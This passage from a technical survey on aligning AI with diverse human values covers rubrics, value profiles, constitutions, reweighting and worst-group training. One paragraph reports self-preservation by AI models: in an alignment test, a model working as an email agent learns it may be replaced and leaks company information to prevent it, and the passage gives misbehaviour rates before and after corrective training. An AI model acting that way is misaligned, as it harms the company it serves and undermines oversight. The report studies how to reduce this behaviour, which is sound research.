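and the researchers divide the total by the highest one possible. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it adds 10 points (5 × 2). A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 also adds 10. The formula therefore takes account of how strongly people feel, which comparisons miss, but it also gives extra influence to anyone who rates everything at 10.

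To test the rubrics on new answers, the researchers had a language model rewrite the most popular original answer to 140 of the prompts twice. The model worked up to three criteria from the rubric into one rewrite and aimed only for general helpfulness and clarity in the other. Then 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries ranked the original and both rewrites. When two versions had different rubric scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60 per cent of the time, for both rubrics and for both returning and new participants. The rubrics agreed more often with the crowd's average ranking, with the full rubric putting about 75 per cent of pairs in the right order and the core rubric 76 per cent.

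The two figures differ because people disagree. Suppose that in every pair, 70 per cent of people prefer the same answer. A score that always matched the majority would still predict only 70 per cent of individual choices. A score that matched the majority on three pairs out of four would predict 60 per cent (0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30). The rubrics are therefore better at predicting the majority's choice than an individual's.

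The 75 per cent figure may also overstate how well the rubrics capture people's values. On the four original answers, which participants had just read when they wrote their criteria, the full rubric matched the crowd's preferences on only 61 per cent of pairs and the core rubric on 58 per cent. Those answers had a wider range of scores, which should have made them easier to rank. One possible explanation is that people preferred both rewrites to the original. A score that detected only general improvement would then get two of the three pairs right without capturing anyone's values. Separate results for the two rewrites would help to settle this. Researchers would also have to train a reward model on the same people's rankings and test it on the same pairs to find out whether criteria carry more information than choices.

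The test covers new answers and new people but not new prompts, since each rubric belongs to a single prompt. A criterion such as "cite evidence from real-world pilots" might apply to many questions, but someone would have to decide which ones.

The core rubric is easier to use but hides disagreement. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted answers to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted them to explain the Islamic context. The core rubric includes neither criterion. In another prompt, a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" but did not say what those beliefs were. The core rubric gives a higher score to an answer that affirms that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, so a parent with traditional religious beliefs would get help explaining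 beliefs they don't hold. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that core rubrics often reflect the biases of the dominant views among participants. The full and core rubrics order about 90 per cent of pairs the same way, so readers can't tell from average accuracy whose views the core rubric drops.

A written rubric makes such problems visible. Anyone who objects to a criterion can delete it and recalculate the scores, whereas nobody can find and remove a single value from a reward model's parameters.

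### Descriptions inferred from ratings

Most existing datasets contain ratings without reasons. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and guess the values behind them. It described these values in a *value profile*, a short text with descriptions such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A smaller model, trained on other people's ratings, then used the profile to predict the person's remaining ratings. People can read and correct their own value profile, whereas a low-rank reward model's user weights are hard to interpret.

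To measure how much information a profile keeps, the researchers compared the smaller model's prediction error when it was given nothing about the person, their past ratings, or only their profile. If the errors were 1.00, 0.90 and 0.93, the ratings would reduce the error by 0.10 and the profile by 0.07, so the profile would keep 70 per cent of the useful information. The best profiles kept more than 70 per cent on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. In the moral dataset, however, each "rater" was a value, right or duty instead of a person. PRISM was too small to give a clear result.

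Profiles also predicted ratings better than a person's full demographic details, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation is highly informative. Demographics added little on most of the other datasets, but combining them with profiles generally worked best.

The researchers then looked for groups of people with similar values. A program chose two, four or eight profiles from 100 candidates, looking for the set that best predicted everyone's ratings when it assigned each person to the closest profile. On the toxicity data, two groups kept 60 per cent of the useful information and predicted ratings better than grouping people by country. Four groups predicted hate speech ratings better than grouping by religiosity, and political opinions better than grouping by ideology.

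On political opinions, the clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the program had no information about anyone's politics. On toxicity, they cut across every demographic group and differed mainly in how much offensive language people tolerated. A developer who tries to correct skew by balancing a toxicity panel by age, gender and country could therefore still recruit too many people who tolerate offensive language. Clusters can't replace demographic groups, though, because the program can't assign people to a cluster until they have rated something.

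The profiles are guesses, because several values can explain the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the language model may pick one arbitrarily. They tested only English profiles and expect worse results for values that people don't commonly put into words. The only evidence about a person in an inferred profile is their ratings, and the rest comes from the language model's assumptions about which attitudes go together. If a person states their own reason, the developer gets new evidence about them.

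### Steering a model with 50 examples

Written feedback can also change a model's behaviour without further training. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, did this in four steps:

1. They gave a model the same item twice, once with a comment from a particular perspective and once without.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity both times with a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates this activity into a long list of features, most of them inactive.
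3. They subtracted the second record from the first and averaged the differences over 50 items. The result is a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents the perspective.
4. On new items, they added the vector to the model's internal activity instead of supplying a comment.

They tested this on GlobalOpinionQA and on detecting hate speech and misinformation under legal definitions. GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions with answers from people in different countries. For the survey, the table gives the distance between the model's answers and people's, so lower is better. The other rows give F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

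| Task | Model | No feedback | Steering from 50 samples | All available feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (distance) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.345 | 0.291 | 0.245 |
| Survey answers (distance) | Gemma 2 9B | 0.414 | 0.289 | 0.239 |
| Hate speech (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3 | 30.4 | 23.7 |
| Hate speech (F1) | Gemma 2 9B | 36.8 | 21.4 | 77.7 |
| Misinformation (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 16.9 | 18.7 |
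| Misinformation (F1) | Gemma 2 9B | 12.6 | 17.8 | 18.9 |

Steering made Gemma much worse at detecting hate speech, although Luo and colleagues describe the improvement from steering as consistent. On that task, putting three labelled examples in the prompt worked better than steering for both models (33.0 and 46.3). Steering also produced more nonsensical output, and the best place to intervene inside the model varied with the task and the perspective.

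Both models clearly improved on the survey task, which is the most relevant to learning values. But language models wrote the comments for that task, so the 50 samples were not judgments from 50 members of the surveyed populations. The experiment shows that a small amount of text can shift a model towards a perspective, but not that 50 real comments are enough to learn one.

### From a constitution to unlimited labels

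Written principles can also replace most of the human judging. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles called a constitution. A language model then picks the better answer in each pair according to one of these principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. The rest of the training works as in RLHF.

A model can use ten principles to label a million pairs this way, so the data no longer has to be sparse. If the developer changes a principle, they can have the model relabel everything without recruiting more people.

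The principles can be very general. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which the Constitutional AI team compared detailed constitutions with a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The model trained on the single principle behaved quite well and detected harmfulness better than one trained with RLHF, though more specific principles gave the developers better control over particular behaviours.

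In 2023, Anthropic tried letting the public write the constitution in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants submitted statements on Polis, an online discussion platform, and voted on each other's. The organisers kept the statements with the broadest support. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise the results as too vague to guide a model. They cite statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun", and point out that nothing determines which principle applies in a given situation.

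Their alternative is the *moral graph*. A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and said what ChatGPT should consider when answering it. The chatbot asked what they pay attention to when making similar choices themselves, and summarised their answers on a "values card". A person who began with a slogan might end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience.

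GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and participants voted on whether each person had become wiser. The researchers used the votes to build a graph in which each point is a value card, and an arrow runs from one card to another if a majority considered the second wiser in a given context. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the cards with PageRank, a web search algorithm that here gives a card a high score if it was judged wiser than cards that were themselves judged wiser than others. About 89 per cent of participants considered the final graph fair, even if their own value did not rank highest.

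To test whether the values carried over to other situations, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which cards would be wise to apply to their chosen question. Participants picked cards written for that question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for the other two questions 38.3 per cent of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because software had already selected cards that resembled the participant's own, making irrelevant cards less likely to appear. The cards could also have been general enough to fit almost anything, which is the fault the researchers find in constitutions.

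The agreement about wisdom may also be partly due to GPT-4, since the researchers told it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that GPT-4's biases can affect the process, and they left training a model on the graph to future work.

### Public advice and company decisions

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Spec with the views of the roughly 1,000 people whose criteria later went into CoVal. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Participants ranked answers without commenting on the Spec itself, and GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers by how well they followed it. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual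 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced its rankings. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had learned about people's preferences rather than from the Spec.

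The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some and deferred or rejected others, without asking participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change and a broad group of internal stakeholders gives final approval, so the public has only an advisory role.

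OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out how far the company will adapt its models to individual countries. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. Localisation may change a model's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts it presents. It also can't override a ban on uses such as persecution and mass surveillance. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the reply must state what type of information is missing and why.

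These limits make it harder for a government to use localisation for propaganda. They also leave OpenAI to decide what counts as a balanced answer in every country, so localisation under this policy can correct only part of the skew in a model's values.

### Do principles generalise better than examples?

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether models learn more from an explanation of a principle than from examples of it. The clearest demonstration is in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote two specifications with the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justified them by affordability and the other by support for American culture. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about a different specification, and then trained both on the same conversations about cheese.

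Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were identical, so the reasons in the documents must have determined what each copy learned from the conversations.

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious behaviour, causing harm to avoid being replaced. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking company information. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, caused harm in 68 per cent of cases. Training on examples of good behaviour that included written reasoning reduced this to 48 per cent. Training first on documents that explained the principles, and then on examples, reduced it to 5 per cent. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the corresponding figures were 54, 14 and 7 per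 cent, but with many more examples it reached almost zero without the documents. Explanations therefore reduce the number of examples a model needs, but a large number of examples may be as effective without them.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared training examples with and without reasons in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI system declined to misbehave in situations much like those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI system in the transcripts also explained the values behind its decision, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

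They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These resembled the test much less, yet 3 million tokens (word fragments) of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like transcripts. Part of the gain came from having Claude rewrite its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

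OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less favourable results after training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behave well. Compared with a model trained on documents about badly behaved systems, it did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but not consistently better in realistic conversations or agent tasks. The documents described scenarios instead of explaining a specification, and the researchers deliberately left out later safety training. Li and colleagues got their best results by combining documents with examples, so both differences may matter.

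A team at Google DeepMind found that example conversations reliably improved Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour, while documents helped on most tests but took weeks to get right. Early versions trained on documents could list the desired traits but didn't reliably act on them. Too many example conversations in which the model asked for clarification led one version to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?". *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that giving reasons for rules made little difference once later training rewarded breaking them.

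These experiments support teaching principles alongside examples, especially when examples are scarce. But they measure how well a model follows its developer's principles in new situations, and a model could pass all of these tests with principles that most people reject. The results are therefore evidence that the training generalises to new prompts, but not that it generalises to people whose views the training data doesn't represent.

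### Who chooses the principles and who interprets them

Written principles would avoid the skew in human data only if whoever writes and interprets them were unbiased. The writers have to make choices that more capable models can't make for them because, as OpenAI argues, intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another, and even "helpful and safe" means different things to different people. A representative sample of people can help write the principles, but the organisers still choose the questions, and somebody has to resolve the conflicts.

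How a model interprets a written principle is harder to inspect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that a model fills in the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour the perspectives best represented there. Adding detail to a principle reduces the room for interpretation but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic tested models from four companies on more than 300,000 queries that set one value against another, and found thousands of cases in which the models' specifications contradicted themselves or were open to different interpretations.

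Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the chosen answer depends on how the principles are interpreted. They had language models infer up to 30 principles from the choices in each of three datasets, including PRISM, and then applied the principles to new pairs of answers in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed on 73 per cent of pairs, when chance would give about 50. Rewriting vague principles and removing weak ones raised agreement to 78 per cent.

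They also asked different language models which answer a given principle favoured. The models agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, while a single model agreed with itself 81 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement between models therefore comes from each model's own inconsistency, which may average out over many labels. The remaining gap suggests that models interpret the same words differently, which more labels would not fix.

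Suppose a principle requires the judging model to reject replies that are disrespectful to religion, and the model rejects 10 per cent of a set of replies when members of a religious community would reject 40 per cent. A reward model trained on the judging model's labels will learn the 10 per cent standard, however many replies are labelled. Clifford and colleagues compared models with each other, not with groups of people, so their experiment could not detect an error that all the models share. Such an error is plausible, since nearly all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards secular-rational values in English.

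Developers can check for this by asking members of a group to apply the same principle to a sample of answers. In the example, they could use 200 human labels to estimate the community's rejection rate to within about seven percentage points, which is easily enough to expose the gap. That is far less data than a reward model needs, but some of it has to come from the group.

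## Groups with little data: reweighting and worst-group training

A group can be present in a dataset but too small to affect what a model learns. Pollsters have long faced the same problem, and they usually address it by counting some people's answers more heavily than others'.

### Weighting a sample to match a population

Suppose a developer has one comparison from each of 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and wants to represent a population split evenly between the two. Each person's weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

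weight for A = 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

weight for B = 0.5 / 0.1 = 5

Reward-model training multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weight assigned to the person who made it. If 80 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B prefer blunt answers, the overall share who prefer them is 75 per cent without weighting and the correct 55 per cent with it.

The price is precision, because half of the estimate now rests on 100 people. Statisticians measure the loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise estimate:

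effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The margin of error for the whole population grows from about three percentage points to about five, while the margin for group B alone stays at about ten. If the 100 people sampled from group B are all students, a weight of 5 amplifies their views.

If the sample contains nobody from B, the formula divides by zero. Substituting a very large weight doesn't help, because there are no comparisons from B to multiply. Information about an absent group has to come from outside the sample.

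Weighting can change which group's preference wins in a pooled reward model, but the model still cannot score answers differently for each group.

### Training for the group served worst

Survey weights depend on head counts, and a small group may be easy to serve while a large one is not. A *worst-group objective* looks at results instead. It seeks the model θ that minimises

max over groups g of L_g(θ)

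where L_g is the average penalty on group g's comparisons. The same problem can be written with group weights α_g, which are zero or more and add up to one:

minimise over θ, maximise over α: α₁L₁(θ) + … + α_G L_G(θ)

The two versions agree because the largest weighted sum always comes from putting all the weight on the group with the highest penalty. The second is easier to train, since the weights can move gradually. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied it to direct preference optimisation:

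1. The program draws a comparison at random, so large groups come up more often.
2. It multiplies the weight of that person's group by e^(η × penalty × N/N_g), where η is a step size, N the number of comparisons and N_g the number from that group. The factor N/N_g makes up for how seldom a small group is drawn.
3. It rescales all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. It adjusts the language model to reduce the penalty, taking a larger step if the group's weight is high.

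Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have average penalties of 0.4 and 0.9. If each round multiplies a group's weight by e^penalty and then rescales the weights to sum to 1, the weights become 0.38 and 0.62 after one round and 0.27 and 0.73 after two. As the model improves for the second group, often at the first group's expense, the penalties converge and the weights settle. MRM applies a similar idea to individuals by giving extra weight to users it predicts badly.

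Ramesh and colleagues shorten their method's name to GRPO, which is also the usual abbreviation of group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated method in which a "group" is a set of answers that a model wrote to one prompt, not a set of people. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of alignment methods, avoids the confusion by calling Ramesh and colleagues' method GR-DPO.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) builds on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. The method can find the groups itself. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments are stable. In each round of reinforcement learning, it then finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers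 the lowest average score and trains the language model to raise that score.

The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, and varied their proportions to show why a single reward model is not enough.

| Majority to minority | Pooled model's accuracy for the majority | Pooled model's accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
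| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Predictions for a group that made up a third of the annotators were no better than chance, so the problem can affect large minorities too.

The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF helps is weaker. A language model trained with it beat the model it started from 57.5 per cent of the time by one group's standard and 60 per cent by the other's. With a pooled reward model trained on a ten-to-one mixture, the figures were 55 and 45 per cent. But MaxMin-RLHF had learned from an even mixture, and a pooled reward model trained on the same mixture gave 56 and 52 per cent. The test also used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

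Reward scores from different groups' models also can't be compared directly. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its Bradley-Terry predictions, but it could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. A developer has to choose a common zero point and scale for all groups, because the preference comparisons don't supply either.

Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by comparing prediction penalties, which makes their method sensitive to noise instead. Even a perfect model has an average penalty of 0.69 on a group whose members split 50–50 on every comparison, but only 0.33 on a group that splits 90–10. Worst-group training will keep shifting weight towards the first group even though the model has nothing left to learn about it, and the model may start to fit noise in that group's few comparisons. More data may not fix this. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference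 Optimization* (2025) argues that human preferences are inherently noisy and that collecting more of them is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. It would be better to compare how far each group's penalty is above the lowest achievable for that group, though estimating that minimum also takes data.

### When the worst-served group is also rare

A worst-group method must learn a group's preferences before it can protect that group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the MaxMin-RLHF experiments with smaller minority groups. The minority had to make up about 20 per cent of the data before it came close to parity with the majority.

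Their alternative is a low-rank reward model with weights for each group instead of each person, so the majority's comparisons help train the scoring functions that both groups share. They tested it on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, both artificial groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted them short and the minority wanted every step explained. The table shows the minority's average score. A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

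| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared functions | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was very small. In mathematics, it made results worse once the minority reached 15 per cent, probably because the group then had enough data of its own and the shared functions did not fit its tastes perfectly.

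Mukherjee and colleagues also derive an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, even if the group's own data doesn't. Taken literally, the bound would cover a group that supplied no comparisons, which can't be right, because a group's own weights can only be estimated from its own choices. It is more believable that sharing across groups leaves only a few weights to estimate from each group's data.

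Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, give a weaker guarantee for a method without shared functions. The bound on the fitted model's error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons from that group. They also object that ordinary worst-group training changes only the mixture of groups and assumes that prompts and preferences within each group will stay as they were in the data. TPO also trains against small harmful changes to the prompts and against some wrong or altered choices.

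TPO also limits how far the group weights can move from the groups' shares of the data. If the shares are 90 and 10 per cent and the limit is 0.2, the smaller group's weight can rise to at most 0.3. *STaR-DRO* (2026), a related method that tracks which groups remain difficult over time, also caps the extra weight a group can get. These caps reduce the damage a very noisy group can do, but they also limit the help for a group that the model really does serve badly.

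### Learning what sets a country apart

Another way to use scarce data is to concentrate on what an existing reward model doesn't already know. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did this for seven countries with few participants in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. For each country, their method, SCPO, works as follows:

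1. A "global" reward model, trained on general preference data, scores both answers in each of the country's comparisons.
2. The program discards comparisons where the global model clearly agrees with the participant. In the basic version, it keeps only those where the model gives the participant's choice less than a 50 per cent chance.
3. It weights the rest by e^((score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)/β), up to a maximum of 1, where β sets how sharply the weight falls.
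4. It trains a copy of the global model on the weighted comparisons.

With β = 1, a comparison gets a weight of 0.82 if the global model scores the rejected answer 0.2 points higher than the chosen one, but only 0.05 if the gap is 3 points. SCPO therefore learns mostly from mild disagreements, on the theory that strong ones are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views.

The researchers held out 15 per cent of each country's participants and tested how many of their choices each reward model predicted. They used two global models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Tülu 3.

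| Training on the country's data | OpenAssistant, seven-country average | OpenAssistant, Mexico | Tülu 3, seven-country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 51.6% | 62.6% |
| All comparisons, equal weights | 62.1% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 52.9% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 56.8% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 63.4% | 61.8% |

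Filtering alone did worse than chance on average because a model trained only on comparisons the global model gets wrong learns to contradict it, even where the country agrees with it. Adding the weights fixed this. With the same weighting, training on the 58 per cent of the data chosen by the filter gave an average of 63.7 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent for a random sample of the same size.

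Compared with ordinary training on all of a country's data, though, the tuned version with OpenAssistant gained 1.3 percentage points. With Tülu 3, weighting alone gained about 0.2 points and filtering made results worse. The large improvement for Mexico shrank after tuning, and its percentages are consistent with a test set of only 122 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about nine points. The study describes no separate data for tuning, so the tuned results may also be somewhat too high.

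The tuned version also probably learned little about what sets the countries apart. On the comparisons where participants disagreed with the global model, it predicted 28.7 per cent of choices, against 27.4 per cent for ordinary training. The untuned version reached 40.6 per cent but lost accuracy where the country and the global model agreed. Oh and colleagues warn that a very high score on these disagreements could indicate a biased model. Their warning is reasonable for one of their examples, an answer about slicing cheesecake that trailed off into computer code. But someone may well have deliberately preferred another strongly divergent answer, which called a New Zealand political party one "for white middle aged men and women", and SCPO's weights cannot distinguish a sincere minority view from a mistake.

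In a second test, the researchers compared the models' scores with national survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA. SCPO raised average similarity from 83.0 to 89.7 per cent, while group preference optimisation (GPO), which adds a separate network to predict a group's preferences, reached 83.3. But the test covered only four countries, chosen because SCPO had already done well there, and the published comparison omits ordinary training on each country's data.

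### Gains for small groups without losses elsewhere

Improving results for the worst-off group can make them much worse for everyone else. Suppose 95 per cent of users value model X at 0.9 and model Y at 0.5, while the other 5 per cent value X at 0.4 and Y at 0.45. Y is better under a worst-group objective, even though choosing it over X gains the minority only 0.05 and loses the majority 0.4. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be overly conservative and lower average performance. Their method reduces the conflict by adding the user's group to the prompt, so the model can give each group different answers.

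Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, aim instead for a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one group better off and none worse off. They start with a personalised reward model that uses a learned entry for each user along with examples of that user's past choices. Training then has three stages:

1. The program trains this model on everybody's comparisons. Because the majority dominates the data, the result serves as the majority's specialist.
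2. It continues training a copy on each minority group's comparisons, which produces a specialist for each.
3. It trains one final model on all the data to match both the users' actual choices and the strength of preference predicted by the specialist for each user's group.

The finished model needs only the user's entry and history, not a group label. All users in the experiments were simulated. Personal-LLM had 100 users, and the minority was the 15 per cent whose choices the others shared least. DSP had 500 users, who each preferred one of five writing styles. Three of the styles were each preferred by only 5 per cent of users.

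| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF (a learned entry for each user) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Penalty on differences between users | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
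| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

VPL and GPO served the minority group in Personal-LLM worse than a pooled model did, so personalisation alone did not protect minorities. PAFO, which builds on P-RLHF, improved on it for both groups in both datasets.

PAFO's advantage over simple reweighting is much smaller. The Personal-LLM minority consisted of 15 users with 20 test comparisons each, so PAFO's lead of 75.0 to 73.3 per cent is a difference of five comparisons out of 300. The reweighting was also very mild. Zhao and colleagues tried minority weights of 1.1 to 1.3, but giving the 15 per cent minority as much total influence as the 85 per cent majority would take a weight of about 5.7. They did not compare PAFO with any worst-group method.

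PAFO's final model kept roughly a third of the specialists' gains for minorities and avoided their losses for the majority. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist alone reached 86.7 per cent for the minority but only 74.5 for the majority. On DSP, the figures were 82.7 and 49.4. PAFO is a useful compromise where one model must serve everyone, but it gives small groups much less than their data could support.

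### Who draws the groups

All these methods depend on how people are divided into groups. Suppose Chileans have an average penalty of 0.5 and New Zealanders 0.6, so worst-group training favours New Zealanders. If the Chileans consist of two equal camps with penalties of 0.3 and 0.7, treating the camps as separate groups would make the training favour the second camp instead, although nobody's preferences have changed. Using ever smaller groups doesn't solve this, because each would have fewer comparisons and a noisier estimate.

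Oh and colleagues used countries as their groups and acknowledge that this can obscure minorities within them. Most disagreement in the Community Alignment survey was within countries, which suggests this limitation is serious. The PRISM data that Oh and colleagues used are also entirely in English, so the reward models for Mexico and Chile learned only from people willing to chat in a foreign language.

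Grouping people by their choices avoids the need for demographic categories. MaxMin-RLHF sorted its simulated annotators correctly after four rounds, but those annotators had clear, consistent tastes by design. The members of Zhao and colleagues' Personal-LLM minority share only having unusual preferences, so they may disagree with one another as much as with the majority. Their average can improve while some of them do worse, which is the failure that group methods are meant to prevent.

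### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such conflicts are unavoidable. Their "alignment trilemma" holds that no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, need only manageable amounts of data and compute, and be robust to disturbances all at once. They estimate that current systems use 1,000 to 10,000 samples, while true global representation would require 10 million to 100 million. They claim a proof in the abstract but state their main bounds without deriving them, so the argument depends on their definitions.

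It calls a model ε-representative if

|average value of the model to the population − value estimated from the reward model| ≤ ε

This is a condition on an average, so a model could meet it while failing an entire minority. It is also fairly easy to check for a given model. If values run from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 9,600 people is enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. A developer who wanted that precision for each of about 1,000 groups, and could learn nothing about one group from another, would need about ten million people. Widening the margin to 0.05 would reduce that to about 400,000.

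The claim about required resources rests on a bound proportional to 2^d / (ε² × n × δ), where d is the number of features that describe a context, n the population size and δ the permitted risk of failure. With 50 yes-or-no features, 2^d is about 10¹⁵. Exponential growth makes sense if what is learned about one combination of features doesn't apply to any other. If the features' effects added up, 50 numbers would describe them, and another 1,225 would cover every interaction between two features. The bound also falls as the population grows, but in another formula in the same paper, the required resources rise in proportion to population size.

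The paper defines a model as robust if its average value stays above a minimum in all but a fraction δ of randomly drawn disturbances, such as altered inputs or poisoned data. Testers can check this with random trials. If a model passes 3,000 without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. The argument that robustness is impractical uses a much harder standard, in which the model must withstand the worst possible disturbance rather than random ones.

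Shared structure therefore lowers the estimates considerably. If the 1,000 groups fell into 20 clusters, each with its own shared values, about 190,000 people would be enough even for the margin of 0.01. Shared scoring functions can also remove the exponential requirement, although each group must still supply enough choices to estimate its own weights. In Mukherjee and colleagues' results, however, sharing left the smallest minorities well short of the scores possible with their true preferences. Sahoo and colleagues list structured values and narrower threats among the ways forward. They concede that worst-case reasoning may overstate the requirements, and see "vast room for improvement" before current systems reach any theoretical limit.

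Giving a small group more weight improves its representation but makes the result somewhat less robust to manipulation. In the weighted sample of 1,000, each member of group B counts as much as nine members of A. Suppose both groups are evenly split on a question and ten fake accounts join B, all giving the same answer. Support for that answer rises from 50 to 52.3 per cent with weights, and to 50.5 per cent without them. A developer who gives rare groups more influence therefore has to check more carefully who belongs to them.

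## Populations with no data: predicting the values of people nobody asked

Reweighting can't help a population that is absent from the data, so a developer who wants to serve that population must either ask its members or predict their values from other evidence.

Suppose a developer has comparisons from people in 40 countries but none from Ethiopia. Any prediction about Ethiopians rests on three assumptions:

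1. Their values vary along dimensions that the developer knows from elsewhere, such as the importance of religion.
2. Something observable about them, such as nationality, age or education, predicts where they stand on those dimensions.
3. The relation between these observable facts and people's values is the same in Ethiopia as in the 40 countries.

The World Values Survey has interviewed people in Ethiopia, so researchers can hide the answers, predict them and check the result.

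### How well the assumptions hold

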